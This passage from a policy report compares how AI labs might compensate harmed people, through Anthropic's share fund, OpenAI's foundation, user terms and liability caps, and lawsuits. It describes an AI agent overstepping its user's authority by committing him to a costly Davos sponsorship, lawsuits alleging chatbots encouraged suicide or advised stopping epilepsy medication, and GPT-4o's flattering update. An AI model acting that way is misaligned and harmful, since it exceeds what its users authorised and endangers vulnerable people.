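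A forerunner of this idea is the "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed in 2020. It is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. The company would owe nothing until its profits reached a set fraction of the world's economic output. Above that it would owe a rising percentage, much as income tax bands work. The best time to sign would be before anyone knew which company would win, because each company would then expect that it would probably never have to pay.

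Anthropic would owe nothing yet under a windfall clause that took effect once annual profits reached 1% of world output, which is more than $1 trillion. Rijo reports that the company took in $17 billion and made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A fund of shares can pay out much sooner, because investors pay today for profits they expect in ten years. But unlike the windfall clause, Anthropic's fund has no formula that fixes when the company owes money and no contract that someone could enforce.

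### How the Anthropic fund works

Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026 in *Investing in the public benefit*. The company committed 5% of its shares to it, "subject to stockholder approval", and said its board could add more as the company grew. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as displaced workers. Anthropic wrote that "bolder approaches may be needed" than the $200 million it had already committed.

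More detail came eight days later in the prospectus. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an explainer from a small website that discloses its own use of Claude, compares the two documents line by line. Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares, or 5% of its fully diluted total on 30 June. That total, which must have been about 16.9 billion, includes shares the company has not yet issued but may have to, for instance to employees with stock options.

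The fund's shares are Class N shares, which Anthropic created mainly for business partners. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), they have the same rights as ordinary Class A shares except the right to vote, and they generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. The lack of a vote therefore shouldn't reduce what the fund can sell them for. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final November prospectus, describes Class N the same way. The other fund terms given here come from the October filing, and the final prospectus takes precedence if it changed any of them.

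Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, LLC, which Anthropic wholly owns, holds the shares. The shares legally exist, but Anthropic leaves them out of the share count in its accounts while the fund holds them. This makes sense because a company doesn't become poorer by moving its own shares to a company it owns. Other shareholders bear the cost only when the fund sells a share or gives one away.

It isn't clear whether stockholders approved the transfer. On 21 October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still seeking their approval. By 26 October Anthropic was describing the transfer as done, and Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the filing. Delaware law lets stockholders give approval by written consent, without a meeting, and a private company with a few large investors could collect enough signatures in a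 week. Stockholders probably approved the transfer this way, but Token Runner could not confirm it.

The board can issue the fund up to another 2% of the company's shares each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone. The milestones start from the public offering price of $83, so the first three are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. The closing price must have been above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and the average over the ten days before the board issues the shares must also be above it. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Zinner, so even if the price rose above $124.50 immediately, the fund couldn't receive its first addition before the spring of 2027.

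If the board gave the maximum at all three milestones, the fund would hold about 11% of the company, according to Token Runner. The first addition alone would be worth about $45 billion. But the board can give less, or nothing. Anthropic compares the design to the escalating share awards that technology companies give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead. The comparison is partly fair, but an executive who meets the conditions of an award can usually sue for the shares.

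The board also decides who gets paid. Until it approves a separate governance structure, it "will determine the allocations and distributions" from the fund, and it can sell the shares or give them to someone else. This is less worrying than it would be elsewhere because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. The founders control the vote for the other three. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and nobody on the board or the trust represents the people who might need the fund.

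### What the "roughly 20%" consists of

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) lists three parts: the new fund, the founders' pledges, and a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares employees pledge. About half of the employees take part.

Anthropic gives no breakdown, but one can be estimated. The seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares and have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). That comes to about 1.35 billion shares, or 8% of the fully diluted total. Adding the fund's 5% makes 13%, which leaves about 7% for the employees' pledges and the match.

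The founders' part is the largest and the least certain. At $83 a share it would be worth about $112 billion, before subtracting anything they sold in the offering. But Sataua reports that the prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients still open. A founder could choose medical research or animal welfare, and displaced workers would get none of the money. The founders would also lose little power by giving the shares away, since each of them keeps a say over the founders' controlling vote as long as they hold on to 2% of their original shares.

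The employees' programme is further along. Anthropic recorded $541 million of expenses for the match in 2025, about 4% of its operating costs, and some shares have already reached charities. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) identifies two charities that hold Anthropic shares, which Dario Amodei votes. None of this money is specifically for people harmed by AI, so of the 20%, only the fund's 5% has a stated connection to displaced workers, whom Anthropic mentions only as an example.

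### What the fund could pay for

At the offer price of $83, the fund's 846,840,960 shares are worth $70.3 billion. This assumes that Anthropic didn't split its shares between the October filing and the offering. It probably didn't, because a valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, which is what you'd expect from 16.9 billion plus the new ones Anthropic sold. A two-for-one split would have produced about twice as many. Because of the new shares, the fund now holds a little less than 5% of the company.

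This is by far the largest sum in the report that could conceivably reach the bookkeeper. It is more than 150 times the $450 million in grants, and enough to pay a million people $30,000 a year for two years and four months. If 25 million people lost their jobs, which is Boston Consulting Group's upper estimate, it would cover a single payment of about $2,800 to each of them.

The fund couldn't raise all of this quickly, though. Anthropic's public offering was the largest ever, with 980 million shares, and banks spent weeks finding buyers for them. The fund would be selling almost as many. If it sold them in a month, it would push the price down and get much less than $70 billion.

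### When the lab fails, the fund shrinks

Suppose an Anthropic model helps someone shut down hospitals in several countries, and people die. Customers leave, governments restrict the model, lawyers start gathering plaintiffs, and investors sell. If the share price falls by 70%, the fund's $70.3 billion becomes about $21 billion just as the hospitals and patients need money. The million people in the earlier example would get eight months of support instead of 28.

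A 70% fall is severe but plausible. Meta lost about three quarters of its market value between September 2021 and November 2022 without causing any disaster. BP lost about half of its value in the ten weeks after its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, even though its oil fields were still valuable. An AI lab has fewer assets of that kind, and much of its value comes from the expectation that customers will trust its future models.

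Financiers call this wrong-way risk, which means that a protection loses value in the same event it is meant to cover. Fire insurance from a company that owns only the house next door has this problem. The risk comes from what the fund holds, so no amount of goodwill at Anthropic would remove it.

Unlike accidents, job losses from AI would mostly come when the labs' shares are rising. If Anthropic's models become good enough to replace millions of bookkeepers, the company will probably be worth more, and its board could add shares to the fund as the price passed each milestone. A fund of shares in the labs is therefore a fairly sensible way to pay for displacement, though a poor way to pay for accidents. But the models that replace bookkeepers might come from OpenAI or a Chinese company while Anthropic falls behind, in which case Anthropic's fund would lose value just as the bookkeepers lost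 their jobs.

The fund could reduce the problem by selling some shares in good times and buying something safer. If it had sold half of its shares at $83 and put the money into short-term government bonds, a 70% fall would leave it with about $46 billion instead of $21 billion. But it would gain less if Anthropic kept growing, which may be why a company that believes in its future would be reluctant to do this. Anthropic has announced no plan to do so.

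### Could Anthropic's creditors take the fund?

Anthropic's creditors can't normally seize a separate company's assets, but Anthropic's ownership of that company is itself an asset. If Anthropic went bankrupt, whoever ran the bankruptcy would probably take over this ownership, and with it the power to sell whatever the fund held. A Colorado bankruptcy court allowed this in 2003, in *In re Albright*, where the bankrupt person was the only owner of a limited liability company. Carefully drafted governance rules can make this harder, for example by requiring an independent manager's consent, but Anthropic had not published the fund's rules when it filed its prospectus.

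If Anthropic couldn't pay its suppliers and lenders, its shares would be close to worthless, whoever held them. Shareholders come last in a bankruptcy, behind lenders, suppliers and people who have won lawsuits, and they usually get nothing. Anthropic would have large debts to pay before them. Zinner puts the commitments that fall due in the twelve months after 30 September at $70.7 billion, almost exactly what the fund is worth. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, also offers Anthropic $42 billion of notes at 9% interest to cover the rent on its chips.

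It matters much more for anything the fund buys by selling its shares. If the fund sold $20 billion of shares, bought bonds and still held them when Anthropic failed, Anthropic's creditors would probably get the bonds. Some of those creditors might be victims with court awards, but they would have to share with landlords and chip suppliers. Displaced workers, who have no legal claim, would get nothing. Selling shares to buy bonds therefore protects the fund from a fall in the share price but leaves it exposed to Anthropic's creditors, unless an organization Anthropic doesn't own holds the bonds.

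Money that an independent charity already has is safer, but courts can sometimes take it back. US bankruptcy law lets them reverse some gifts that a company made in the two years before it failed, if it was already insolvent at the time. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its bankruptcy managers recovered donations from several recipients, including the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Nobody has accused Anthropic of fraud like FTX's, but the rule also applies to honest companies. It is therefore best for a lab to give the money away while it is financially healthy.

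### Why Anthropic chose a company over a charity

Anthropic says it chose a limited liability company instead of a charity "to give adjustability between different forms of giving". A company does have more flexibility, because if its board agrees, it can quickly make payments and investments that would be difficult for a charity. An American charity can give money to individuals, but it generally has to show that they belong to a group in need, such as the poor or the victims of a disaster. A bookkeeper who has lost $50,000 a year in income might not qualify if she has savings and a working husband. A charity also can't easily invest in a business that retrains her, or pay everyone in a town regardless of income.

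But the rules that make a charity slow also protect the people it is meant to serve. A charity has to use its assets for charitable purposes, and it can't hand them back to the donor. It publishes accounts, and a state attorney general can sue if it misuses the money. Anthropic's fund has none of these protections by default. In a bad year, its board could decide that research inside Anthropic was the best public benefit available and sell the shares to pay for it. Anthropic has promised that none of the fund's equity will pay for lobbying or political giving, but Token Runner notes that this promise is in the company's announcement and not in the prospectus.

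Most criticism of the fund concerns what Anthropic has left open. EconoTimes pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive support. Token Runner pointed to the missing breakdown of the 20% and the word "discretion". These complaints are reasonable for a $70 billion fund, but the fund was only a few days old, and the company said it would publish more about the fund's structure and governance in the coming months. It may also be wise not to fix the rules before anyone knows whether the main problem will be white-collar unemployment or something else. Still, Anthropic could have decided who would choose the recipients and left the choice itself for later.

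### The OpenAI Foundation and the other labs

The OpenAI Foundation has a much more secure claim to its shares, though grants for workers are a small part of its plans. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the for-profit company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Later share sales have probably reduced the foundation's percentage and raised the value of its stake.

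Anthropic owns its fund, while the OpenAI Foundation is an owner of OpenAI. This matters in a bankruptcy because a company's creditors normally can't take its shareholders' other property. If the foundation sold $20 billion of shares and bought bonds, it would keep the bonds even if OpenAI failed. Because the foundation is a charity, its directors can't return the money to the company, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold them to its charitable purposes.

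The foundation is less independent than this suggests. At the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company. A director who thinks the foundation should sell OpenAI shares to protect the public from an OpenAI failure would have to explain this to colleagues who are trying to persuade investors to buy them. The stake also has the same wrong-way risk as Anthropic's fund. A 70% fall in the share price would have cut the stake's original value from $130 billion to $39 billion.

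The foundation has spent little so far compared with what it owns. The $1 billion it pledged in March 2026 for the following year is less than 1% of the stake's value in 2025. US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. That rule may not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but at 5% it would be giving away $6.5 billion a year. A charity whose shares are rising quickly has a respectable reason to wait, since it may be able to give more later, but people who lose their jobs in the meantime need help sooner.

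Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have set aside shares for people whom AI harms. The founders of Google and Meta have planned to give shares to other causes. When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, its founders wrote that they intended to devote about 1% of its equity and profits to philanthropy. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his wife Priscilla Chan promised 99% of their shares in the company, then called Facebook, to good causes. They too chose a limited liability company for its flexibility. They have since concentrated on science, which shows that the purpose of such a fund can depend on the interests of the people who control it.

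### The six questions

| | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic founders' pledges | OpenAI Foundation's stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it covers, and for what loss | Nobody in particular; Anthropic mentions workers as an example | Whatever causes each founder chooses | The public in general, through the foundation's charitable purposes |
| Set aside or promised | Set aside, in a company that Anthropic owns | Promised | Set aside, in a separate charity |
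| Trigger | None | None | None |
| Who decides | Anthropic's board, until it approves another arrangement | Each founder | The foundation's directors, most of whom also sat on OpenAI's board in 2025 |
| Withdrawal | The board can sell the shares or change their use | At any time | The money can't go back to OpenAI, but the directors can change the grants |
| Size | About $70 billion at $83 a share; $21 billion after a 70% fall | About $112 billion at $83 a share, if the founders sold nothing | About $130 billion in October 2025; $39 billion after a 70% fall |

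Anthropic could do better on most of the measures compared here without giving up more shares. Its board has yet to approve a governance structure, so it could still transfer the shares to independent trustees who have no power to return them. It could also require the trustees to sell a fixed number each year and to make payments when a set condition is met. For example, they could pay wage insurance to anyone who loses a job in an occupation where employment has fallen by a tenth. A laid-off bookkeeper could then check a published statistic and apply. The drawback for Anthropic is that it couldn't change its mind later.

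## Protection and compensation for users

Users harmed by an AI system have no public equivalent of unemployment insurance. If someone ends up in hospital after following a chatbot's advice on medication, or their AI agent pays the wrong person, what happens next depends mostly on the lab.

A user who has been harmed needs a way to report it and a person who reads the report. Someone whose life is in danger needs crisis help within minutes. Later, users need to find out what went wrong and recover what they lost. People who rely on a model also need notice before the lab withdraws it.

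### Reporting harm

The closest thing to a complaints procedure in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) is the dispute process that comes before legal action. The user describes the problem in an online form, and the two sides then have 60 days to settle it informally. In that time, either side can ask for a settlement conference, which the other has agreed to attend. A user who knows about this clause can therefore talk to someone from OpenAI, but 60 days is too long for anyone in danger. OpenAI also offers an appeal, but only to people who think it wrongly closed their account.

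Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) give users a support address and mention a thumbs-down button. If a user presses the button, Anthropic stores the conversation and may train its models on it, even if the user has opted out of training. This could help stop the model from repeating a bad answer, but a person who has just reported a conversation about self-harm might not expect Anthropic to store it or train on it.

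Neither company promises in its terms to investigate a report or explain what went wrong, so the user's best evidence is usually the saved conversation. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use such logs to work out where an agent departed from what its user authorised. But a log doesn't show whether the lab's monitoring detected the danger, and Anthropic may delete a user's data once the account closes.

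### Users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users are in distress. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society puts these figures at 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Gizmodo calculated that about nine million messages a week contained signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

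These figures are more than a year old. They show how many people could get a bad answer from ChatGPT when they are especially vulnerable, not how many it has harmed. Mental illness is common, many of these users would have been in distress anyway, and some probably got help because of a conversation with ChatGPT.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's estimates is a June 2025 study of roughly 4.5 million Claude conversations. It found that 2.9% were emotional or personal, according to ICTworks, a website about technology and international development. The figures aren't comparable, because most emotional conversations are not emergencies.

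OpenAI says its models have improved. According to the news site DIGIT, an updated version of GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91% of test conversations about suicide. OpenAI deliberately tested difficult conversations, so applying the other 9% to 1.2 million people would exaggerate the problem. However, OpenAI also set the standard and judged the responses itself.

When a conversation turns to suicide, the main chatbots usually show a helpline number. This costs a lab very little and could save a life if the number works. Researchers led by Adrián Arnaiz-Rodríguez at ELLIS Alicante in Spain tested leading models with crisis messages from 12 datasets. ICTworks reports that they found some answers were generic or didn't suit the user's location, and that the worst answers were about self-harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a company that keeps an international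 directory of helplines. This should make wrong numbers less common.

Helplines still need people to answer calls. If one in a hundred of those 1.2 million people called a helpline, there would be 12,000 calls a week, most of them to charities and public services. Google's charitable arm said in April 2026 that it would give crisis lines $30 million over three years. The wellbeing grants from OpenAI and Anthropic fund research, not counsellors. A lab could instead pay a helpline a fee for each person it refers, so that funding would grow with the number of calls.

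Protection for minors begins with age limits. OpenAI accepts users from age 13 with a parent's consent, while Anthropic requires users to be 18. Neither rule does much to stop children who lie about their age. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, sued it over his death. Parents who link their account to their child's can restrict its use and may receive an alert if OpenAI believes the child is in acute distress. The controls help only if the parents know about the account and the teenager agrees to link it. OpenAI has since started estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. Feedbagel's *OpenAI Reports 0.07% of Weekly ChatGPT Users Show Signs of Mental Health* also mentions OpenAI's "Trusted Contact" feature, which alerts a loved one to mental health concerns.

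### Grants for research on wellbeing

Anthropic has set up a $5 million programme to pay outside teams to build tests of how models affect users' wellbeing. Diet and exercise advice that is sensible for most people who want to lose weight could be dangerous for someone who has described a history of disordered eating. Anthropic wants the tests to cover long conversations, because people often don't mention thoughts of self-harm at the start. It also wants them to catch models that refuse too much or comply too readily, and it asks for clinicians to help design them. Any developer will be able to use the results.

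ICTworks puts the typical grant at $500,000 to $1.5 million, which would mean funding for three to ten teams. Applications closed on 21 September, so the tests probably won't be finished soon.

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) announced a smaller programme of up to $2 million, which drew more than 1,000 applications. Grants range from $5,000 to $100,000, and OpenAI says the money comes from the company, not the OpenAI Foundation.

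Good tests could be worth far more than they cost, because a better answer from ChatGPT reaches everyone who asks the same question. No counselling service could reach that many people for $5 million. But users already harmed by a model can't apply to either programme for treatment or money.

### What the terms allow

Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot has accepted a contract that limits what the lab owes them. This table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms with Google's (2026) terms for US users. California law governs all three.

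| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most the lab will pay | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
| Free user | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| User who has paid $20 a month for a year | $240 | $120 | $240 |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days; small claims court also possible | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County |
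| Class actions | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Notice if a service ends | Advance notice, with a refund of unused prepayments | Tries to give reasonable notice but may give none | Reasonable notice, except in urgent situations |

All three labs provide their services "as is", meaning they don't promise the services will work. OpenAI and Google also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. Anthropic goes further and denies liability for damages of any kind, even foreseeable ones. It adds the cap in case a court refuses to enforce this denial.

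In arbitration, a private decision-maker hears the dispute instead of a judge and jury. It can be quicker and cheaper than going to court, and OpenAI has agreed not to claim its legal costs unless the user's case is frivolous. The ban on class actions is a bigger problem for users. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $240, but if 100,000 people each lost that much, a class action for the combined $24 million would attract lawyers. OpenAI lets an arbitrator hear similar claims in batches of up to 50, but each person still has to file their own claim.

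Some cap is reasonable, because a company that answers billions of questions, many of them for free, can't accept unlimited liability for every mistake. Most software companies have similar clauses. But the same $100 cap seems harder to justify when it covers both a ruined dinner and a week in intensive care. A lab could keep the cap for ordinary losses and drop it for physical injury.

The liability caps apply only as far as the law permits, so they may not cover every claim. California courts generally don't let a company contract out of liability for deliberate harm or gross negligence, and Google acknowledges this in its terms. Minors can usually cancel a contract they have signed. Anthropic has told investors that its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous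 AI Agents*.

### The Davos sponsorship

A real case suggests what the terms would mean for someone with a serious loss. Yao retells a New York Times story about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a corporate sponsorship that would cost Heyneman 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

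Suppose another user had the same experience, had to pay the full $31,000, and had been paying a lab $20 a month for a year. The cap would limit compensation to $240 if the agent came from OpenAI or Google, less than 1% of the loss, and to $120 if it came from Anthropic. To get even that, the user would have to show that the lab was liable, and Anthropic's terms make users responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf. If the organisers also sued Anthropic, the terms would require the user to pay Anthropic's costs.

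The user's bank might not help either. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but the bank could argue that anyone who gives an agent their card details has authorised it to spend.

The user's best argument might be that they never agreed to the sponsorship. Anthropic told investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the person who deployed it. Yao would ask whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the user shared with the agent, or a step the agent chose and never showed them. On these facts, it looks like the second. But even if the user won on this point, the organisers would bear the loss and the lab would pay nothing.

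To recover the money, the user would have to overcome the lab's liability cap and show that the lab was at fault. In California, a developer can't escape liability merely by saying that the AI acted autonomously. OpenAI's terms also allow the user to go to small claims court, but an individual can claim only $12,500 there. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, asked in September 2026 whether an innocent user should answer for a result that nobody foresaw. Under the terms of all three labs, that user bears most of the loss.

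### The better deal for businesses

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic promises paying business customers, but not consumers, that it will defend them and pay any judgment if someone sues them for copyright infringement over Claude's output. The contract's liability cap of 12 months' fees doesn't apply to this indemnity. Anthropic's prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

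The indemnity covers only intellectual property claims and has many exceptions. For example, it doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own data or from combining Claude's output with another company's technology. If an agent wiped a firm's customer database, the standard terms would exclude payment for the lost data and limit any other compensation to a year's fees. A large customer may negotiate better terms, but a small firm that suffers a serious model failure is in much the same position as a consumer.

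Competition is probably the main reason for the difference between business and consumer protection. In 2023 many companies hesitated to use AI because they feared copyright lawsuits. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all offered to cover business customers that year, and a lab that refused would have lost sales. Few consumers choose a chatbot for its liability terms, and copyright owners rarely sue people over small personal projects.

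There is also a principled case for the indemnity, because a lab knows what it trained its model on and its customers don't. It makes sense for the lab to carry the risk, which can be large. Anthropic's settlement with authors was $1.5 billion. But a lab also knows much more than a consumer does about how often its model gives dangerous medical advice, so by the same reasoning it should carry at least part of that risk too. The labs could reply that harm from bad advice depends partly on what users type and whether they check the answer, which a lab can't control. That supports sharing the loss, but it hardly justifies limiting the lab's liability to $100.

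### Deaths and injuries in court

The first prominent case involved Character.AI, a smaller company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued it in Florida in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. She alleged that the company had designed a dangerous product and offered it to children. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead. Google was also a defendant because it had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

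In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others for undisclosed amounts. The settlements spared the families a trial, but no court decided whether the companies were liable, and other families can't use the amounts to estimate what their own claims are worth.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but nobody intervened. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its reply that November, it said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards. It also argued that he had broken its terms, which required a parent's permission and told users not to rely on the answers alone. A lab can therefore use its terms to blame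 the user, even where the liability cap might not hold.

Google faces a similar claim over Gemini. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued the company in California. He alleges that the chatbot drew his son into a delusion that it was his wife, and then encouraged him to kill himself. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

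By autumn 2026, new cases were arriving every few days. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI in one week in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three new suits that week, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another suit, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. A Canadian mother has sued in California over her daughter's suicide (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*).

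These are allegations. The families may find it hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death, because a person who talks to ChatGPT about suicide may have been suicidal before the first message. The epilepsy case may be simpler, because the parents allege that a specific instruction led to a specific medical harm.

The states have an advantage over private plaintiffs because they never accepted OpenAI's terms, so the arbitration clause and the ban on class actions don't bind them. But penalties in such cases often go to the state rather than to the people who were hurt. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in a San Francisco courtroom who were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The answer would come too late for anyone who needed therapy or had to pay for a funeral in 2025.

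### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning in August 2025, on the day it released GPT-5. Some users who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year described the loss as something like a bereavement. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, and Sam Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could be several hundred thousand people. Developers could keep using GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

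OpenAI's terms probably didn't require even 15 days' notice. The company promises notice and a refund if it discontinues a service, but it had removed only a model, and ChatGPT was still running. Google's terms would protect users better, because Google promises reasonable notice of material changes that make a service worse for them. Anthropic can withdraw all or part of its consumer service without notice and accepts no liability for doing so. It does give business customers 30 days' notice if it ends their contract for its own convenience.

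A serious argument against long notice before a model is retired is that, if the model is harming people, every extra week of notice prolongs the harm. The users who most want to keep it may also be the ones it harms most. This concern applies to GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily.

OpenAI had already kept GPT-4o available for more than five months after bringing it back, so urgency can't explain why the final notice was so short. The company could have closed the model to new users immediately and given people who depended on it a few more weeks and a human counsellor to talk to. That would have cost money, and the terms didn't require OpenAI to do it.

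### The six questions for a harmed user

The consumer terms and the business indemnity are promises the labs wrote themselves. A lawsuit can bring in much more money, but only for people who can prove their case and wait for the outcome.

| | Consumer terms | Anthropic's copyright indemnity | Injury lawsuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it covers, and for what loss | Users, for a small part of their losses | Paying business customers, for intellectual property claims against them | Injured users and bereaved families, for the harm they can prove |
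| Set aside or promised | Promised in a contract | Promised in a contract | Neither, until a settlement or judgment |
| Trigger | A finding that the lab is liable | A claim against the customer | A settlement or judgment |
| Who decides | An arbitrator for OpenAI; a California court for Anthropic and Google | A court, or Anthropic if it settles | A judge and jury, or both sides if they settle |
| Withdrawal | The lab can change its terms | Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice, but not for past events | The lab can appeal but can't cancel a judgment |
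| Size beside the loss | $100 to $240 for a free user or a $20-a-month subscriber | No cap | No fixed limit; Character.AI and Google kept their settlements secret |

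## Protection for public services and other organisations

Unlike a lab's customers, an organisation that has never dealt with the lab hasn't agreed to a $100 liability cap, so it can ask a court for everything it lost. But it has no account with the lab, no support address and no promise of notice, and it may never find out that a model was in its systems.

A hypothetical water utility serves 3,000 people and employs one part-time technician. It doesn't use AI, but its pumps and billing run on software with weaknesses that a capable model could find. It needs warning before such models become common, and help fixing the weaknesses. If a model gets in anyway, the utility needs to know quickly so that the technician can change the passwords and check the pumps, and someone has to pay for the clean-up. A hospital in the same county uses a model to sort referrals, so it also needs a way to keep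 working if the model becomes unavailable.

### Early warning

The clearest warning so far came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The company described it as "strikingly capable" at hacking and released it only to a small group of trusted organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. Holding a model back while telling people what it can do gives defenders some time. Criminals also learn what will soon be possible, but they would find out anyway once other developers caught up.

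Governments can also pass on warnings if they learn of threats in advance. In May the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models before release, adding to its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website. In August the White House invited the labs to discuss a voluntary framework for cybersecurity tests, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The administration told developers that the framework won't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This leaves a gap, because nobody can switch off a copy that a criminal has already downloaded.

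Test results help the water utility only if officials turn them into instructions that one technician can follow, such as "Install this update by Friday." Telling him that models are getting better at hacking is not much use.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme uses Mythos for defence. Members run the model on their own software to find weaknesses, then fix them before attackers can exploit them. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase joined at launch, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June 2026 it expanded the programme to about 150 organisations.

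Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, the freely available code inside most commercial products. Credits made up as much as 96% of the total.

A credit is a discount on the lab's own product. It costs Anthropic only the computing power needed to run the model, which is probably well below the price it charges, and like Claude Corps it may bring in new business. Credits are still a generous offer to a bank with hundreds of security engineers, because the bank couldn't have bought access to Mythos elsewhere. They would help the water utility much less. If the utility got $10,000 in credits and the model found 40 weaknesses, the technician would have more to fix but no extra time to do it. With $10,000 in cash, the utility could hire a contractor to work on the fixes for about two weeks.

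The utility is very unlikely to be a member anyway. The US has about 6,000 hospitals, 50,000 community water systems and 90,000 local governments. If Anthropic had given all 150 places to water utilities, it would have reached 0.3% of them. The $4 million in cash would come to $80 per water system.

Still, Anthropic had a good reason to start with large software companies. When Microsoft repairs a weakness in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits for free, and no programme that dealt with hospitals one at a time could reach as many. Small organisations may gain more from Glasswing in this way than they would from being members.

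An update only protects organisations that install it. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in May 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 had broken basic security rules, and some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of the software to see what the company repaired. A utility that installs updates every three months could therefore be in more danger before its next round of updates than if nobody had found the weakness.

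Google has paid for something closer to what the utility needs. In 2023 it announced $20 million, with up to $1 million per clinic, for university clinics where students give hospitals, schools, utilities and local governments free cybersecurity help. Students come and go, and a clinic can't watch a utility's systems overnight, but it can help with basic fixes such as changing default passwords.

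### OpenAI's programmes and the money for AI resilience

OpenAI has made its security tools available to more people. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, lifts some restrictions for security workers who prove their identity. OpenAI also added $10 million in credits, and in April it said it would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A contractor who looks after ten small utilities could plausibly get in, which would help all ten. But a programme this large is more likely to admit an impostor.

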